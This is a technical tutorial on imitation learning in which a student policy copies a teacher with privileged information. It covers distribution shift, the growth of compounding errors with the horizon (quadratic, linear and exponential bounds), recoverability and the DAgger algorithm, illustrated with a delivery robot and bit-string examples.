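# Distribution shift when a student policy copies a teacher that sees more than it does

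## Why a student is trained to copy a teacher that sees more

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the student, learns to act by copying another decision-maker, called the teacher or expert. In the simplest case, the teacher and student see much the same thing. For example, a person drives a car while a computer records the camera images and the steering angle, and a neural network then learns to produce the angle from the images.

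In robotics, the teacher is now often a program too, and researchers give it information the student will never have. For instance, the teacher may get the exact position of every obstacle while the student gets only a camera image. In *Learning by Cheating*, a lecture on this practice, Bagnell notes that earlier imitation work assumed the teacher and student had the same information. Dropping that assumption makes good teachers much easier to obtain, but it also gives the student a new way to fail, in addition to one that imitation learning already had.

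### A planner with a map, a robot with a camera

Suppose a delivery robot with one forward-facing camera has to cross an office building to the mail room. Its builders also have a planner, a route-finding program that uses the full floor plan, the robot's exact position and the location of every box left in a corridor. With this information, the planner can compute a good move at any moment, but the robot can't use it on an ordinary working day because nobody will be there to enter the boxes' locations.

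Kahn, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *PLATO*, a method for teaching simulated drones to fly through clutter, describe problems of this kind with a few quantities. The state $s_t$ is the full condition of the world at step $t$: here the robot's position and speed, the walls, the boxes. The observation $o_t$ is what reaches the robot's sensors, and the action $a_t$ is what the robot does next. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, given some input. Let $\mu(a \mid s)$ stand for the teacher's policy, which takes the state as input, and $\pi(a \mid o)$ for the student's, which has to make do with the observation. Each step carries a cost $c(s_t, a_t)$ between 0 and 1, say 1 for every step the robot spends stuck or bumping into something. A run lasts $T$ steps, the horizon, and the aim is a student whose expected total cost is low:

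$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

$J$ therefore lies somewhere between 0 and $T$. (Many papers maximise rewards instead of minimising costs, which only flips the sign.)

The camera image does not in general determine the state. It doesn't show what is behind the robot or around a corner, and a single frame doesn't show the robot's speed. This is called partial observability. The student can partly make up for this by remembering, so Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, let the student's policy depend on its whole history of observations and actions. So $o$ can stand for a single image or for everything the robot has seen so far.

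Let $d_\pi$ be the state distribution of a policy $\pi$, meaning how often each state occurs when $\pi$ is in control, averaged over the $T$ steps of a run. The total cost $J(\pi)$ is $T$ times the average cost under $d_\pi$, so a policy has to do well in the states that it brings about itself.

The obvious way to train the student is behaviour cloning. The planner drives, a computer stores each camera image together with the planner's action, and the student learns to predict the action from the image. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, write this for a teacher and a student that look at the same moment through different sensors. In the notation above, with $f$ for the camera that turns a state into an image, it comes to

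$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\mu}\left[ D\big(\mu(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid f(s))\big) \right]$$

where $D$ measures disagreement, for example the squared difference between two steering angles. Both of the troubles to come are already visible in this line. The average runs over $d_\mu$, the teacher's states, and the two policies take different inputs.

### The two-stage recipe

The standard method has two stages, which almost always take place in a simulator. The first builds a teacher that acts on the simulator's true state. The second trains a student to reproduce the teacher's actions from the kind of sensor input available in the real world.

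The teacher can be anything that acts well. Kahn and colleagues use a planner that recomputes its trajectory at every step from the true state and a model of the drone's physics. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) starts from a driver that follows hand-written rules and reads the exact positions of all other cars from the driving simulator CARLA. The teacher can also learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

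Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) took the last route with a four-legged robot in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*. They write the state as a pair, $s_t = \langle o_t, x_t \rangle$, where $o_t$ is what the robot can measure about its own body and $x_t$ is what only the simulator can supply, such as the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the friction, and the forces where foot meets ground. The teacher gets both parts. The student has no camera and gets only a record of its joint and motion sensors, up to two seconds long in the version used on the robot. It learns to match both the teacher's action and the teacher's internal summary of the terrain. During this second stage of training, the student does the walking and the teacher supplies the right action for each state the student reaches, a procedure known as DAgger. The finished student walked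 through mud, snow and running water, although the simulator had contained only rigid ground.

The recipe is still common six years later. *ViLoMan* (2026) applies it to humanoid robots that handle objects. The software builds two observations from each simulator state, one for the teacher and one for the student, and stores the teacher's action with the student's observation. *PTLD* (2026) does much the same for robot hands with touch sensors.

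### What the detour buys

A student trained directly to act from images has to learn which features of the image matter and, at the same time, which actions work well. *Learning by Cheating* (2019), a driving paper that shares its title with Bagnell's lecture, argued for learning these one at a time. The teacher first learns to act without having to interpret images. The student then learns to interpret them, with the teacher supplying the right actions.

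As Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) note in *To Distill or Decide?*, computing the best policy under partial observability is intractable in the worst case, even with a complete description of the problem. The first stage of training avoids this difficulty by solving an easier problem in which nothing is hidden. This does not guarantee that a copy of the resulting policy will work well when some information is hidden.

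Using a planner as the teacher also makes labels easier to get. Bagnell points out that people are often bad at the task and slow to produce enough data. A planner can label as many states as the computer can simulate. It can also label any state, such as a simulated robot stuck nose-first against a wall, whereas a recording of a human driver covers only the situations that driver got into. Kahn and colleagues add a practical reason for using a planner, which is that theirs does all the flying during training, so a partly trained network can't crash the drone.

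When Lee and colleagues trained the same student network directly, with the reward and algorithm they had used for the teacher, it failed even to learn to balance. That result comes from one robot and one algorithm. *When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?* (Mu, Li and colleagues, 2024) made a broader comparison on 16 simulated tasks. Copying a teacher did clearly better than direct training on the hard tasks, and its results varied less from run to run. On the easy tasks it did about as well or slightly worse. It took less computing time on most tasks, because the slow work of rendering images and training a vision network happens only in the second stage, but where both methods could solve a task it needed about as many simulated steps.

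The newest evidence favors training directly from images. In *One Phase Is Enough*, Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms this way, using an existing vision network that had been trained on natural photographs and that they left unchanged. They compared this with the two-stage recipe, using the same vision network and the same amount of computation. In simulation, the direct method did about 9% better in relative terms. On a real arm inserting a peg into a hole, it succeeded 66.7% of the time, against 23.3% for the two-stage recipe. The study covered only three manipulation tasks, with 20 or 30 real trials per policy, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. The result also fits the earlier findings. Mu and colleagues suspected that direct training struggled on hard tasks because the vision network had to learn from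 noisy trial and error, and using an already trained network removes that difficulty. The case for the two-stage recipe therefore depends a good deal on how hard it is to learn to see, which has been getting easier.

In both comparisons, the direct method also used the simulator's true state during training, to judge how well the student was doing. The dispute is about whether to copy a teacher that sees more, and much less about whether to use the extra information at all.

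### What the teacher may know

Privileged information is information that the teacher has during training and the student lacks at deployment. It is often physical, like the friction under a robot's foot or the true position of a cube that a robot arm has to pick up. In *Learning by Cheating*, it is the layout of the streets and the position of everyone in traffic.

A teacher can also have more precise information than the student. The rule-based driver that Nguyen and colleagues examined knows the other cars' exact speeds and accelerations, so it can pass them with margins that would be unsafe for a driver estimating speed from a camera. It also reacts to pedestrians hidden from the student's cameras, and it follows a detailed route, while the student gets only a single target point ahead. In one of Bagnell's examples, the teacher's extra information is a single number, the speed at which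 a simulated robot is supposed to run. The student learns only whether it is currently going fast enough.

In a system with several robots, the teacher's extra information may be what the other robots see and do. Cai and colleagues count this as a type of privileged information, and a central planner has it when directing a whole team. The teacher may also have information about the future. In *ViLoMan*, the teacher uses a reference trajectory, a movement laid out in advance, which the student does not receive.

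A language model can also be trained to copy a teacher that sees more, with no sensors involved. The student's observation is the text so far, its action is the next word, and the teacher is a model that assigns probabilities to that word using extra input. In *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026), the extra input is a complete "privileged trace", a text that the student never sees.

Simulators already hold most of these things in memory. For training outside a simulator, Kahn and colleagues suggest adding motion-capture cameras or a better GPS receiver and removing them afterwards.

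### Two mismatches

In a long straight corridor with both walls in plain view, the delivery robot's planner just steers towards the middle. Any image shows how far off-centre the robot is, so the camera captures everything the planner's choice depends on. The planner steers well, so every training image comes from within a few centimetres of the middle. The student copies the planner imperfectly and drifts half a metre to the left, where a wall fills most of the image. No training image looked like this, so the network's next action is unpredictable.

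This is a mismatch of states, meaning that $d_\pi$ differs from $d_\mu$. More recordings of the planner's driving would help little, because they would also come from the middle of the corridor. A few hundred images taken near the wall, each labeled with the planner's output, would probably help.

Now suppose the robot is at a T-junction, where two identical-looking corridors lead left and right. Each day, boxes outside the camera's view block one of the corridors, with equal probability. The robot picks a side and the run ends there, so $T = 1$, with a cost of 1 for picking the blocked side. The robot's starting position doesn't depend on its policy, so $d_\pi$ and $d_\mu$ are the same. The planner's expected cost is 0. The student sees the same image whichever side is blocked, and the training data pair that image with "left" half the time and "right" the other half. Its expected cost is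 1/2 whatever it does, and more training examples would not reduce it.

The mismatch here is in what the student and teacher can see. Mammadov and colleagues define it formally as two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ that look the same to the student, $f(s_1) = f(s_2)$, but in which the teacher acts differently. If such pairs occur with nonzero probability, no student can match the teacher exactly, and researchers call the shortfall the imitation gap. Mammadov and colleagues also state that the gap vanishes if, once the student's observation is known, the rest of what the teacher sees doesn't help predict the teacher's action. A student can therefore lack a great deal of the teacher's information without harm. For example, the planner's map may include every room on the floor above, but the robot doesn't need that information if the planner's moves on the robot's floor don't depend on it.

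*PAST* (2026) gives a purer example with a longer horizon. A student writes strings of $T$ random bits, and a checker accepts a string only if all its bits are equal, so the student succeeds with probability $2^{1-T}$, or once in 512 tries for ten bits. The teacher sees the last bit of the string the student has just written and recommends that bit at every position. The teacher would succeed every time if it wrote the string itself using that bit. But the student sees only the bits before each position, which carry no information about the last one. Averaged over many strings, the advice is half zeros and half ones, which matches what the student already produces, so training changes nothing. All of the advice was for positions in the student's own strings, so a mismatch of states cannot explain the failure.

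In longer tasks, missing information and unfamiliar states tend to occur together. If the run continues past the junction, on half the days the student ends up facing a pile of boxes in a corridor that the planner would never have entered. Missing information has led the student into an unfamiliar state, a knock-on effect of the kind Mammadov and colleagues observed in their experiments. The robot looks much as it did in the first corridor, stuck somewhere its training never covered. The planner can still label the new images and teach it to back out, but extra labels at the junction leave the student as undecided as before. The student needs to look down each corridor before choosing, and the planner never demonstrates this because it has the map.

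## How small copying errors grow over a long task

If the delivery robot's student had the same inputs as the planner, the junction with the blocked corridor would no longer be a problem. But the student would still learn from a limited number of demonstrations, and in a small share of states it will pick a different action from the planner's. The effect of such an error depends on where the robot ends up and whether the student has learned how to act there.

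Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Take a teacher that always picks the same action in the same state. Let $\epsilon$ be the student's error rate on the teacher's states, meaning the probability that $\pi$ picks a different action from $\mu$ in a state drawn from $d_\mu$. Each step costs between 0 and 1, as before. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\mu) + T^2\epsilon$$

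If the teacher chose the actions and the student only predicted what it would have done at each step, the student would make $T\epsilon$ mistakes per run on average. The bound on the extra cost when the student chooses the actions is $T$ times larger. For a 100-step task with a 1% error rate, that means an average of 1 mistake on the teacher's path and an extra cost of up to 100 when the student acts.

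### Where the two factors of T come from

The proof depends only on the student's first mistake. If two identical robots start in the same place, one driven by the teacher and the other by the student, and chance events turn out the same for both, they pass through the same states until the student first picks a different action. So the first mistake always happens in a state that the teacher also visits, where $\epsilon$ applies.

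Let $\epsilon_t$ be the student's error rate at step $t$ of the teacher's runs. The average of these over the run is $\epsilon$, so they add up to $T\epsilon$. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. After that, assume the worst, which is that the student pays 1 at every remaining step while the teacher would have paid nothing. Counting step $t$ itself, there are $T-t+1$ such steps, so

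$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ is the number of steps at which the student can make a mistake, and the other is the number of steps it may then spend in unfamiliar states.

This bound is loose. If the error rate is the same at every step, the middle sum is only about half of $T^2\epsilon$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) also accounts for the fact that a first mistake can happen only once, so its probability at step $t$ is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. With $T=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, a student that never recovers from its first mistake then has an average extra cost of about 37. The paper gives the limit as $\min\{T, T^2\epsilon\}$, because a run of $T$ steps can't cost more than $T$. At $\epsilon = 1/T$ the two terms are equal,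 so the bound of 100 in the example is just the maximum possible cost. To guarantee an extra cost of at most 1, $\epsilon$ has to be as low as $1/T^2$, which is one error in ten thousand for a task of 100 steps and one in a million for a task of 1,000.

Some students reach the bound. The paper that introduced DAgger, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011), cites a problem in which the copied policy has cost $(1-\epsilon T)J(\mu) + T^2\epsilon$. A student has exactly this cost if all its errors fall on the first step and it cannot recover from them. With $T=100$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, it makes an error on the first step in 10% of runs, incurring a cost of 100 each time, and matches the teacher exactly in the other 90%.

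### A student that repeats its own mistakes

Ross and colleagues also quote a formula that Matti Kääriäinen published in 2006 for the number of mistakes in a sequence. A very simple task produces it. The student has to write $T$ bits, all of which should be 0, and the state is the last bit written. The teacher writes 0 in every state. The student has instead learned from the teacher's strings to repeat the last bit, and at each step it writes the opposite bit with probability $\epsilon$.

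On the teacher's strings, the last bit is always 0, so the student is wrong only when it slips. On its own strings, one slip gives it a 1 to repeat, and it goes on writing ones until it slips again. Let $w_t$ be the probability that bit $t$ is wrong. Either the previous bit was wrong and the student repeated it, or the previous bit was right and the student slipped:

$$w_t = w_{t-1}(1-\epsilon) + (1-w_{t-1})\,\epsilon, \qquad w_0 = 0$$

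The solution is $w_t = \tfrac12\big(1-(1-2\epsilon)^t\big)$, and adding this up over the whole string gives Kääriäinen's formula for the expected number of mistakes:

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac12$$

With an error rate of 1%, it works out as follows.

| Length $T$ | Mistakes on the teacher's strings | Mistakes on its own strings | $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
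| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 9.4 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |
| 200 | 2 | 75.9 | 400 |

Going from 10 bits to 20 multiplies the mistakes by about 3.6, close to the factor of 4 that quadratic growth would give. Later the growth slows, because the student is never wrong more than half the time. At 100 bits it makes about 29 mistakes, far below the bound of 100 but far above the single mistake its builders would expect from testing it on the teacher's strings.

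### Why more of the same data may not help

Every string in the training data consists of zeros, so "write 0" and "repeat the last bit" fit the data equally well. A million more such strings would not distinguish the two rules, but a single string in which the teacher writes 0 after a 1 would. The planner's recordings from the corridor lack the same kind of example. Ross and colleagues found that extra demonstrations did not improve their cloned students at two video games, largely for this reason.

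More demonstrations of the same kind can still lower $\epsilon$, and a student that makes no mistakes doesn't need to know what to do after one. The extra data helps as long as it makes the student more accurate on the teacher's states. It stops helping when the student is too simple a function to fit the teacher any better, as a linear steering rule probably is. Then $\epsilon$ can't fall any further, and the remaining errors continue to hurt the student's performance on tasks of every length.

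### When a mistake can be undone

In the worst case of the proof, one wrong action ruins the rest of the run, but often the damage is smaller. Ross and colleagues measure this damage with a number $u$, which later papers call recoverability. It is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the robot bumps into a wall and the planner needs five steps to back out, $u$ is about 5. If it rolls down a staircase, $u$ is about as large as the number of steps left in the run.

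Suppose a student has error rate $\epsilon'$ on the states that it reaches itself, so the average now runs over $d_\pi$. Ross and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi) \le J(\mu) + uT\epsilon'$$

Suppose the student acts for the first $t$ steps and the teacher acts for the rest. Raising $t$ by one replaces one teacher action with a student action, in a state the student's earlier actions led to, and the teacher still finishes the run. This adds no cost if the two actions agree and at most $u$ if they differ. If they differ on an average fraction $\epsilon'$ of the steps, raising $t$ from 0 to $T$ adds at most $uT\epsilon'$ to the expected cost. With $u=5$, $T=100$ and $\epsilon'=0.01$, the extra cost is at most 5.

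A cloned student can make many mistakes even when the task is recoverable. In the bit-string task, the teacher writes 0 after any mistake, so $u=1$, which is as recoverable as a task can be. The cloned student still gets 29 bits wrong. Its error rate on its own strings is 0.287 instead of 0.01, so $uT\epsilon'$ is 28.7. Recoverability limits the damage from each error on the student's own states, but behaviour cloning doesn't measure or reduce those errors. A different training method has to do that, and if $u$ is close to $T$, even such a method has a quadratic bound.

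### How many demonstrations a clone needs

The bound assumes that the student already has error rate $\epsilon$, so it gives little information about whether cloning would produce such a student from $n$ demonstrations. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning copies the teacher perfectly after a single demonstration in Ross and Bagnell's example.

They therefore asked how well any learner could do with $n$ runs on tasks with a finite number of states, $|\mathcal{S}|$, whose dynamics it doesn't know. Up to a constant factor, cloning a deterministic teacher gives an extra cost of at most $|\mathcal{S}|T^2/n$, and no other method does better in the worst case, even if the learner can choose the actions during those runs and ask the teacher what to do at each state. In their hard cases, the learner eventually reaches a state not seen in training. It knows neither what the teacher would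 do there nor where any action leads, so it can only guess, and a bad guess ruins the rest of the run. If the learner does know the dynamics, the extra cost grows no faster than $T^{3/2}$.

That seemed to settle the matter in favour of quadratic growth, until Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, obtained linear growth from plain cloning. They make three assumptions about a deterministic teacher and its student. The teacher is realizable, which here means that some setting of the student's network reproduces it exactly. The student uses the same network at every step. And training minimises the logarithmic loss, the sum of $-\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ over the teacher's actions, which is also the usual loss for language models. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the network can represent, taken to be finite for simplicity, and let $R$ be the largest possible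 difference in total cost between two runs. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

If each step can incur a loss of up to 1, $R$ equals $T$ and the error grows linearly with the horizon. If the whole run gets a single pass-or-fail score, $R$ is 1 and the error does not depend on the horizon.

The improvement comes from counting runs that contain a mistake instead of individual mistakes. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the student disagrees with the teacher at least once during a run. By the two-robot argument, $\rho$ is the same whether the teacher or the student is driving, since their paths coincide until the first disagreement. Moving from the teacher's states to the student's therefore adds no penalty. The student does worse than the teacher by at most $R\rho$, and training brings $\rho$ itself down to around $\log|\Pi|/n$.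 The older analysis used that figure for the error rate per step, then multiplied it by $T$ to allow for mistakes spread over many different runs.

Mistakes spread over many runs are easy to detect. A student that makes a mistake on 1% of steps makes at least one in 63% of 100-step runs. Its chance of matching ten full demonstrations of that length is about 1 in 23,000, so if the network can represent a policy that makes no mistakes, training will almost certainly select that policy. Longer demonstrations are more likely to expose a student's mistakes. This doesn't help the student that repeats its last bit, because by assumption it makes mistakes however it is trained.

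Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps. They gave student and teacher the same network architecture and rescaled the rewards so that longer runs didn't count for more. The student's shortfall did not grow with the horizon, and in the Atari game it shrank slightly. It did grow when a small language model completed strings of brackets. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the teacher becoming more complicated as the strings get longer, and the teacher's network weights did get larger with length.

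This agrees with the quadratic result of Rajaraman and colleagues because their learner may need a separate rule for each step, in which case what it learns about a state at step 3 doesn't help it in the same state at step 70. With $T$ rules to learn, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the formula above becomes quadratic. Foster and colleagues also show that querying the teacher can help in this setting if the task is recoverable. They prove that if the student uses one network for all steps, as nearly everyone does in practice, no interactive method can improve on the linear rate for every set of policies.

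### When actions are continuous

These bounds count each of the student's actions as either right or wrong, which makes sense for button presses and words. But a steering angle is a real number, so a student that outputs 4.98 degrees when the teacher chose 5 counts as wrong. In practice this happens at every step, so $\epsilon$ is 1 and the bounds are useless. It is more natural to measure the distance between the two actions, but small distances can grow. If each step multiplies the robot's deviation by 1.1, a deviation of one millimetre becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

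This can happen even in stable systems, in which disturbances die out by themselves. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove it in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, for systems that are stable both when left alone and when the teacher is in control. The teacher is smooth and deterministic. The student learns only from demonstrations, doesn't know the dynamics, and must also be a smooth, deterministic function of the current state. For some such problems, the student's error when it acts is exponentially larger in $T$ than the best achievable error on the teacher's data.

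The proof uses two systems, each with its own teacher. Each teacher keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and there are too few demonstrations for the student to tell which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would imitate either teacher poorly. Any student that imitates well therefore amplifies deviations in one of the two systems. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a hard case of this kind, random commands and no commands at all both eventually outperformed every policy they had trained. Both made larger errors at the start, but those errors didn't build up.

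The result depends heavily on the student's simplicity. In the simulations, students that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) did better, and so did diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise. Plain cloning also limits error growth if the teacher's demonstrations are spread widely enough over the states around its path. But if the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

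Later work identifies conditions that limit this growth. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) contains a proof that only a linear factor of $T$ remains if a stability condition holds and the student's action probabilities change gradually with the state. A deterministic student fails the second condition, because even a tiny change of action moves all its probability to a new value. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a worst-case growth of $2^T$ for a student that acts on the current state and about $(k+1)^{T/k}$ for one that acts in chunks of $k$ actions. With $k=8$, error then grows by a factor of about 1.3 per step instead of 2. A student that chooses each action from an older state gets exactly the same reduction, so the benefit seems to come from reacting less to its own latest deviation. *Action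 Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) contains an informal argument that some dependence on the horizon may be unavoidable, because demonstrations can only confirm that the student matches the teacher close to the teacher's own path.

The results fit together because they answer different questions.

| Result | Main assumptions | Growth with $T$ |
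|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | A student with error rate $\epsilon$ on the teacher's states, however it was trained | Extra cost up to $T^2\epsilon$ |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | Finitely many states, unknown dynamics, possibly a different rule at each step | About $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert T^2/n$ in the worst case, for the best possible learner |
| Foster and colleagues | Deterministic, realizable teacher; one network for all steps; logarithmic loss | At most about $T\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$, and no growth if the run just passes or fails |
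| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions; smooth, deterministic student; unknown dynamics; demonstrations only | Exponential in the worst case, relative to the error on the teacher's data |

The two-legged walker also has continuous actions, but its student's shortfall didn't grow. This is consistent with the theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues, which shows that hard problems exist, because walking on flat simulated ground may not be one of them. The theorem covers the worst case, so how often real robots face such problems is still an open question.

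### Imperfect teachers and limited students

People who build these systems often find that querying a teacher during training helps a great deal, even though the linear result for discrete actions seems to leave little reason to do so. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace some of the benefit to noise in the teacher. Suppose that at each step the teacher acts well with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise draws its action from some other distribution, and that the student should match the noise-free teacher. The chance that a $T$-step demonstration contains no corrupted step is $(1-\eta)^T$, or about 0.6% for 5% noise and 100 steps. They prove that once $\eta$ exceeds roughly $1/T$, the number of demonstrations cloning needs grows exponentially with $T$. If the student acts and the noisy teacher labels the states the student reaches, a number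 of runs proportional to $T^2$ is enough. The proof assumes the learner knows how the noise behaves, and they extend it to unknown noise when the underlying teacher is deterministic.

Querying can also help on very short tasks. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task where the teacher behaves in a complicated, random way at step 1 but makes a simple choice at step 2. A clone has to learn the complicated part because the demonstrations don't show how to recover from getting it wrong. A student that can ask the teacher about its own states may do step 1 badly and learn the simple correction. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a method that only has to represent how good each action is, which can be much easier than representing the teacher's choices. In simulated control tasks, the method beat both cloning and DAgger,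 most clearly when the student's network was much smaller than the teacher's.

The assumption of a realizable teacher matters most. Foster and colleagues show that if even the best policy available to the student has an error rate of $\epsilon_0$ per step on the teacher's states, cloning that minimizes the number of wrong actions can again worsen performance by an extra $T^2\epsilon_0$, however many demonstrations there are. The logarithmic loss avoids this only if some available policy comes close to the teacher over whole runs, which is a stricter requirement than a low error rate per step. This requirement may fail because the network is small or, as Sriraman and colleagues mention, because the teacher has more sensory input than the robot. The missing information may do more than a shortage of demonstrations to make errors grow with the horizon.

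## Asking the teacher to label the states the student reaches

In the bit-string task, the cloned student got 1% of bits wrong on the teacher's strings and 29% on its own. The larger error could not be detected from its training data. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues proposed in 2011, targets this larger error directly. The student acts, a computer records what the teacher would have done in every state the student reached, and the student trains again with those examples added to its data. This recording step is called relabelling.

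### The procedure, line by line

Let $\hat\pi_i$ be the student at the start of round $i$. DAgger runs for $N$ rounds.

1. Start with an empty dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and any student $\hat\pi_1$.
2. In round $i$, form the policy that will drive, $\pi_i = \beta_i\,\mu + (1-\beta_i)\,\hat\pi_i$. At each step it takes the teacher's action with probability $\beta_i$ and the student's action otherwise.
3. Let $\pi_i$ drive for one or more runs of $T$ steps.
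4. For every state on those runs, store what the student observed together with the action the teacher would choose there.
5. Add these pairs to $\mathcal{D}$ and keep all the old ones.
6. Train the next student, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on the whole of $\mathcal{D}$.
7. After the last round, test all the students and keep the best.

The action stored in step 4 may differ from the one the robot took. Suppose the delivery robot's student has drifted half a metre left of the corridor's centre and now steers further left. The planner, which has the robot's true position, would steer right. The computer stores the camera image with the label "steer right", but the robot still goes left, and the planner labels the next image too. By the time the robot scrapes along the wall, the dataset holds a series of images that the planner's own runs never contained.

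The mixing weight $\beta_i$ sets how often the teacher chooses the action instead of the student. It is normally 1 in the first round, which makes that round plain behaviour cloning. After that, the simplest choice is to set it to 0, but it can also be lowered gradually, for example with $\beta_i = p^{\,i-1}$ for some $p$ below 1. An early student may be so bad that it spends its runs in states no later student will visit, and labels for those states are mostly wasted. Letting the teacher take some of the actions keeps the runs closer to the states a competent student will reach.

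The drawback is that these states are no longer quite the student's own. Ross and colleagues show that the gap between the two state distributions is at most $2T\beta_i$. The gap cannot exceed 2 on the scale they use, so this bound is informative only when $\beta_i$ is below $1/T$. With 100-step runs, $\beta_i$ first falls below $1/T$ in round 8 for $p=0.5$ and in round 45 for $p=0.9$. For the theory, it is enough that the average of $\beta_i$ over all rounds goes to zero.

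Ross and Bagnell had already tried two other ways of training on the student's states. One of them, forward training, trains a separate policy for each step of the run. The policy for step 1 learns from the starting states and then acts once. The teacher labels the resulting states, the policy for step 2 learns from those, and so on, so each policy trains on the states it will face. But a 1,000-step task needs 1,000 policies, and the robot can't complete a run until the last one is ready.

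SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) starts with the teacher in full control and shifts a little control to a newly trained policy in each round. After $n$ rounds, the teacher acts at each step with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size. Otherwise, the robot picks one of the $n$ learned policies at random. Some of these policies are worse than others, so the result can be unstable. For a task of $T$ steps, the theory calls for an $\alpha$ of about $1/T^2$ and around $T^2\log T$ rounds, which is tens of thousands of rounds when $T=100$. DAgger produces a single policy and needs far fewer rounds.

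### Why training on everything works

Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly $uT$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, at least one of the students satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\mu) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $u$ is again recoverability, the worst damage one wrong action can do. The new quantity is $\epsilon_N$. Let $L_i(\pi)$ be the error rate that a policy $\pi$ would have on the states collected in round $i$, and let $\Pi$ again be the set of policies the student can represent. Then

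$$\epsilon_N = \min_{\pi \in \Pi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(\pi)$$

The error rate $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest rate at which any single policy in $\Pi$ disagrees with the teacher on the states pooled from all $N$ rounds.

The proof uses online learning, the study of prediction in rounds. In each round, a learner chooses a policy before seeing the states on which it will be scored. Its regret, $\gamma_N$, is the amount by which its average error exceeds that of the best fixed policy chosen with hindsight. For a "no-regret" learner, $\gamma_N$ shrinks to zero over the rounds even if an opponent picks the states, so it also shrinks when the states come from the student's own poor driving.

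Take the simple case where the student does all the driving after the first round. Then $L_i(\hat\pi_i)$ is the error rate of student $i$ on the states that it reached itself, which is the number that cloning leaves unmeasured. The best of the $N$ students can't be worse than their average, so, apart from a small correction for the first round,

$$\min_i L_i(\hat\pi_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(\hat\pi_i) \;\le\; \epsilon_N + \gamma_N$$

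Substituting this into the earlier bound for a student with a known error rate on its own states gives $J(\mu) + uT(\epsilon_N + \gamma_N)$. For suitable loss functions, $\gamma_N$ falls roughly as fast as $1/N$, so after about $uT$ rounds the term $uT\gamma_N$ adds only a constant to the bound.

DAgger is a no-regret learner because it retrains on all the data collected so far. By round 20, the newest runs are only a twentieth of the dataset, so the student and its runs change little between rounds. A student trained only on its latest runs could repeatedly learn and forget the same skills. For example, it could forget how to drive down the middle while learning to get away from the left wall.

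The theorem explains why the procedure settles down, but it's a poor guide to how many rounds that takes. It assumes unlimited data in every round, and even then $u=5$ and $T=100$ would call for something like 500 rounds, while published experiments have used between 3 and 20. With only a few runs per round, the required number of rounds grows to the order of $u^2T^2$. The theorem also assumes that the training loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), which holds for the linear students of 2011 but not for neural networks in general.

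### What $\epsilon_N$ takes for granted

The linear growth in the guarantee is proved, but the small error rate is an assumption. Ross and colleagues call it an "error reduction assumption", meaning that whatever mixture of states the rounds produce, some policy available to the student agrees with the teacher on nearly all of them.

This can fail because the student is too simple to handle the middle of the corridor and the area by the wall with the same rule, or because it lacks the teacher's information. Suppose the delivery robot's 100-step run includes the T-junction, where the student can only guess, and that backing out of the wrong corridor takes ten steps. Even if the student copies everything else perfectly, $\epsilon_N$ is 0.5 errors per 100 steps, or 0.005. With $u=10$, the bound allows $10 \times 100 \times 0.005 = 5$ extra steps per run. The robot still drives into the boxes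 every other day on average, but the guarantee holds because those ten-step detours average exactly 5 extra steps per run.

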